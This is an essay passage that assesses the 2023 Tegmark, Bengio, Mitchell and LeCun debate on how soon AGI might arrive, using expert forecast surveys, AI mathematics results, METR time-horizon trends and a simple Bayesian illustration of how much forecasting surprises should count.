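Mitchell's argument conflates the claim that LLMs don't understand the world as people do with the claim that they therefore can't do certain things. An argument about how soon artificial general intelligence will arrive depends mostly on the second claim, because a machine that proved theorems and ran companies would matter just as much if its methods were unlike a person's.

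The hardest tests of that claim have been in mathematics. The research group Epoch AI runs a benchmark called FrontierMath, whose hardest problems, Tier 4, are at research level. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026.

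Mitchell distrusts benchmarks, partly because the answers may have leaked into the training data. That worry doesn't apply to problems that nobody had solved. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the pseudonymous writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Counterexamples, which might take more patience than insight to find, made up a fifth of the AI results among the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

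This evidence counts strongly against LeCun's claim about reasoning. Systems built around language models can reason through problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, whatever one calls the parts added to them. His claim about physical planning is largely unaffected, since a proof doesn't require predicting how physical objects will behave.

The results are weaker evidence against Mitchell's view than they might seem, because in 2021 she included solving complex mathematical problems among the things that are hard for people and relatively easy for machines. Mathematics also needs very little of the knowledge that comes from having a body or growing up among other people. But she and Krakauer had also named abstraction, analogy and reasoning about what would happen if things were different as "precisely the abilities lacking" in AI, apart from limited sparks. It is hard to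 see how a system could settle so many old problems with only sparks of these abilities. Someone could still argue that the machines do something else that produces the same results, but the remaining disagreement would then be mostly about what to call it.

The claim about ability is still plausible for work that depends on unwritten knowledge of people and places, and the results of the Remote Labor Index do not rule it out. But it is now a claim about particular kinds of work rather than about reasoning in general.

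Mitchell's emphasis has moved in the same direction. In 2023 she denied that language models had humanlike knowledge. In her later conversation with Narayanan, she doubted that it was even meaningful to ask whether they "really" think, and said she didn't know when a system crosses the line into actual understanding. In her 2026 essay she lists the successes, including gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and accepts that AI can replace human intelligence in some domains. She still holds that any world models inside these systems "are not like ours". Her evidence is now mainly that their performance is jagged. They do brilliantly on one problem and fail on another that looks much the same to a person, often without being able to judge how reliable their answer is.

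This is a better objection to premise 2 than the one Mitchell made in Toronto, because it doesn't require her to name a task that machines will never manage. AI's abilities are so uneven that a forecaster who took the proofs of 2026 as a sign that AI could soon run a hospital ward would be making the same leap that Tegmark made from language.

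## What the experts' surprise shows about timing

Premises 3 and 4 of Tegmark's argument don't depend on what language models understand. Premise 3 is that around 2020 most AI researchers thought machines were "decades away" from mastering language. Premise 4 is that the experts' mistake about language is a reason to think the rest of general intelligence may also come early. Several teams surveyed researchers before and after 2020, so premise 3 can be checked against their results.

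### What researchers expected before ChatGPT

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports the survey closest to Tegmark's date, conducted mostly in late 2019, and uses the forecasts of 296 researchers. Both teams asked when AI would reach a list of milestones. The table gives the year by which the typical forecast reached a 50% chance.

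| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2019 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | 2024 |
| Handle phone banking as well as human operators | 2024 | 2027 |
| Write a history essay that gets high grades | 2026 | 2029 |
| Write a bestseller | 2049 | 2034 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2032 |
| Prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2059 | 2039 |
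| Reach human-level AI | 2061 | 2060 |

The two columns are only roughly comparable. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that Zhang and colleagues reworded many questions, including the definition of human-level AI. Respondents were asked about a high school essay in 2016 and a college essay in 2019. Each 2019 figure for a single task also comes from only 17 to 26 people.

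Even so, the surveys contradict Tegmark on everyday language tasks. Researchers expected machines to translate, answer customers and write good essays within about ten years. In 2016 they expected only writing a bestseller to take decades, and by 2019 the typical forecast for that had moved up to 2034.

Neither team asked about the Turing test or about "mastering language" in general. A researcher who thought that real mastery of language required human-level intelligence would presumably have predicted it for around 2060, and Tegmark may have had such people in mind. His claim is plausible on that reading, but it is then about what researchers thought language required, which neither team asked them.

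GPT-4 came out about three and a half years after the 2019 survey. If its writing was good enough for the college essay, it arrived six or seven years earlier than the typical forecast. Translation arrived roughly when forecast. The researchers' forecasts for the essay ranged from three years to fifty, so a few were about right, although Tegmark said the researchers "were all wrong".

At least one famous forecast gave a date for passing the Turing test itself. In 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet $20,000 through Long Bets, a website for public wagers, on whether a machine would pass by 2029. Kurzweil bet that one would. In 2020, his date was only nine years away. The bet's rules call for two-hour interviews, so the 5- and 15-minute games that language models have won don't settle it.

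The best evidence that researchers were surprised is how much they changed their forecasts afterwards. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, compare a survey from the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, with one from October 2023. Both used the 2016 definition of human-level AI, under which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The year by which researchers gave a 50% chance of reaching that level moved only from 2061 to 2060 between 2016 and 2022, then fell to 2047 in the October 2023 survey.

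So researchers as a group made much the same inference as Tegmark, but they may have made it too readily. Their forecast for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier, but their forecasts for the 32 specific tasks in both surveys moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 of those moved later. If researchers had learned that AI was progressing faster in general, one would expect their task forecasts to have moved more.

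The 2047 date also depends on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked another group of respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Their answer was 2116, although the two questions sound nearly the same. Wording mattered even within the question about tasks. Respondents who had to name a year for a 50% chance put human-level AI 17 years away, while those who had to give probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. The 13-year shift is smaller than either of these gaps, although it appeared when the wording stayed the same.

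### Forecasts that came too early

Mitchell countered that confident forecasts of thinking machines had failed before. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do", but by 1985 they still could not do most of it.

Not everyone agreed with Simon. When the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled computer scientists in 1972, most put human-level machine intelligence 50 or more years away. The failed forecasts of that period are therefore a reason to distrust confident individuals more than the whole profession.

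In his conversation with Mitchell, Narayanan recalled a more recent failed forecast, Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that radiologists were about to become obsolete. Narayanan thinks such forecasts fail because researchers pick a benchmark that captures a small part of a job, then assume that rising scores will continue until the machine can do the whole job. This leaves out the rest of the job, much of which is easy for people and hard for machines.

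The surveyed researchers predicted some milestones too late and others too early. Those surveyed in 2016 expected AI to beat professional testers at every Atari game by about 2033, and it did so in 2020. Their forecast for poker was also about two years too late. But they expected AI to outplay the best people at the catapult game Angry Birds by about 2020, and Zhang and colleagues reported in 2022 that it still hadn't. They also expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022, but researchers surveyed in 2023 still expected that to happen in the future.

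Zhang and colleagues also counted how many milestones AI had reached by January 2022. The 2016 forecasts implied about four, and AI had reached two. Chance could easily explain the difference, and the count leaves out tasks such as the history essay that AI might have managed if anyone had formally tested it. Still, the count doesn't support the idea that, before ChatGPT, experts generally expected progress to be slower than it was.

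Tegmark responded by urging humility. According to the summary of his position in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, he argued that nobody can simply assume superhuman AI is impossible. The record of expert errors supports him. If experts have made predictions that were decades too early and others that were decades too late, a sensible forecast has to spread its probability over a wide range of dates, including some that are soon.

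Doubts about language models don't rule out AGI arriving soon either. Someone convinced that LLMs are a dead end may still have no good reason to be 99% sure that AGI is more than 30 years away. Other researchers are working on causal reasoning, built-in models of physics and machines that learn through a body, and someone may think of a new approach. Being 99% sure means being almost certain that all of these approaches will fail for three decades. Neural networks, which today's chatbots are built on, were themselves unfashionable in AI research thirty years before the debate. The same uncertainty also counts against being 99% sure that AGI will arrive within 30 years.

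### How much one surprise can show

Humility gives premise 4 some support, because it means not ruling out early dates. Tegmark seems to offer more support, because he treats the experts' surprise about language as a sign of which way their next error will go. A simple calculation, with numbers chosen only for illustration, shows how strong that sign is.

Suppose there are two possibilities. Either experts expect progress to be too slow in everything, or they make this mistake only about language. Before looking at any evidence, give each a probability of 50%. Now machines master language earlier than experts expected. Say this had a probability of 0.6 if experts are too slow about everything, and 0.5 if they are too slow only about language. To update, multiply each starting probability by how well that possibility predicted the event:

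- Too slow about everything: 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30
- Too slow only about language: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

The probability that experts are too slow about everything is now 0.30 divided by 0.55, or about 55%. It has hardly changed, because the surprise was almost equally likely under both possibilities.

Then a milestone unrelated to language also arrives early. The chance of this is 60% if experts are too slow about everything, but only 10% if their mistake is confined to language. The same calculation raises the probability that they are too slow about everything from 55% to about 88%. Surprises in several different areas are therefore much stronger evidence about the rest of AI than a single surprise.

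Milestones that fail to arrive early are also evidence, so anyone who counts only the early ones will end up too confident. If a third milestone, such as folding laundry, does not come early, the 88% falls to about 76%.

In June 2023, Tegmark was close to the 55% stage. He had one big surprise, some older ones in games, and a fair number of milestones that came late.

### Surprises since the debate

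The evidence has become much stronger since then. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compared their forecasts with what happened. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. The specialists had given this a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Both groups had also underestimated progress on benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

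An event with a probability of 8.6% should happen about one time in twelve, so the olympiad result alone doesn't prove that the specialists forecast badly. But the people with the best general forecasting records did worse, which is evidence against the idea that better forecasters would have avoided the mistake.

Researchers made a larger error about research mathematics, even after ChatGPT's release. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues asked when AI would be able to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, without further human input. The respondents put this later than human-level AI, so after 2047. The wave of AI results on famous open problems came in 2026. Some of that work involved people, so it may not all meet the survey's wording, but the forecast still looks about two decades too late, compared with six or seven years for essays.

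Mathematics only partly counts as the unrelated milestone in the example, because the systems that solved these problems grew out of language models. A person who thought experts were wrong only about language might therefore have seen some chance of early success in mathematics too. If that chance was 0.3 instead of 0.1, the probability in the example rises from 55% to 71% instead of 88%, which is still a considerable increase.

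METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress without relying on anyone's opinion. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the length of task that an AI system succeeds at half the time, which it calls the system's time horizon. In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that it had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it would have reached roughly seven hours by November 2026.

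The time horizon reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR estimated that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. So even people who extended the earlier trend would have expected too little progress. If the new rate held, the time horizon would reach a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, in the autumn of 2027.

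That last figure is an extrapolation, and readers could easily repeat the mistake that Narayanan describes. A system at that level would still fail half of its month-long programming tasks, and the measure covers little of what a nurse or an electrician does. But programming is a large part of AI research, so fast progress in programming, unlike progress on Atari games, could speed up progress elsewhere.

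The record since 2023 therefore supports premise 4 better than the record Tegmark could cite at the time. Experts predicted progress too late in language, olympiad problems, research mathematics and long software tasks, all of which a machine can practise on a computer. The clearest cases of experts predicting progress too early are physical tasks and whole jobs, so a forecaster should expect AI to arrive ahead of predictions mainly in work that a machine can practise on a computer.

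### How the debaters' forecasts have fared

Tegmark told The Hub that many people expected superhuman intelligence in two years or even one, and concluded that this was "very imminent stuff". By June 2025, two years after the debate, superhuman AI had not arrived. That autumn, GPT-5 scored 57% on a definition of AGI that Tegmark had helped to write. The forecast was other people's, but he used it to argue that there was no time to wait, so its failure weakens that argument. These forecasters made the same mistake as Simon, although they may turn out to be wrong by far fewer years.

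Bengio's forecast for superhuman AI is harder to score. Von Wendt's summary puts it at 5 to 20 years, or 2028 to 2043, and nothing that has happened so far counts against it. A range that wide is easier to get right, but it also reflects how little anyone knows, as the surveys show.

LeCun predicted that by mid-2028, systems that could reason and plan would replace autoregressive LLMs, which write one word after another. This was the most testable forecast any of the four debaters made, and one commenter on von Wendt's account praised it as "an audacious concrete prediction".

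He has since worked on building the replacement. At Meta, he and his colleagues developed V-JEPA 2, described in a 2025 paper of the same name. They trained it on more than a million hours of video to predict simplified descriptions of what was missing from a scene. After further training on about 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, it could control arms in laboratories it had never seen, picking up objects and putting them down. It chose each movement by predicting the results of the possible ones. At the end of 2025, LeCun left Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, which develops world models of this kind.

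V-JEPA 2 shows that LeCun's approach can produce real planning, but moving objects around a table is far from replacing chatbots. In December 2026, with about 18 months left, autoregressive LLMs are at the core of the leading AI systems. LeCun could point out that these systems now reason, as he said their successors would, and that he no longer considers them pure LLMs. But they do much of their reasoning by writing text one word at a time, the method he expected to disappear. He was right that systems able to reason would take over, but so far he has been wrong about how they would work, and he will lose the bet unless something changes quickly.

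Mitchell gave no date. She told The Hub that she couldn't possibly say what AI would be like in 500 years, but didn't expect it to be able to replace every aspect of what people do "in any near future". Judging by the Remote Labor Index, that expectation has held up so far.

But her claim would have held up almost whatever happened. She didn't say when the near future ends, and replacing *every* aspect of human work and life is such a high standard that AI could transform most jobs without meeting it. She therefore deserves little credit for being right so far. It is also unclear how much she disagreed with her opponents. If she meant that there was a 10% chance of human-level AI within ten years, she was fairly close to Bengio. If she meant that there was less than a 1% chance within 30 years, she was far more confident than the record of AI forecasting justifies, including the failed forecasts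 she cited herself.
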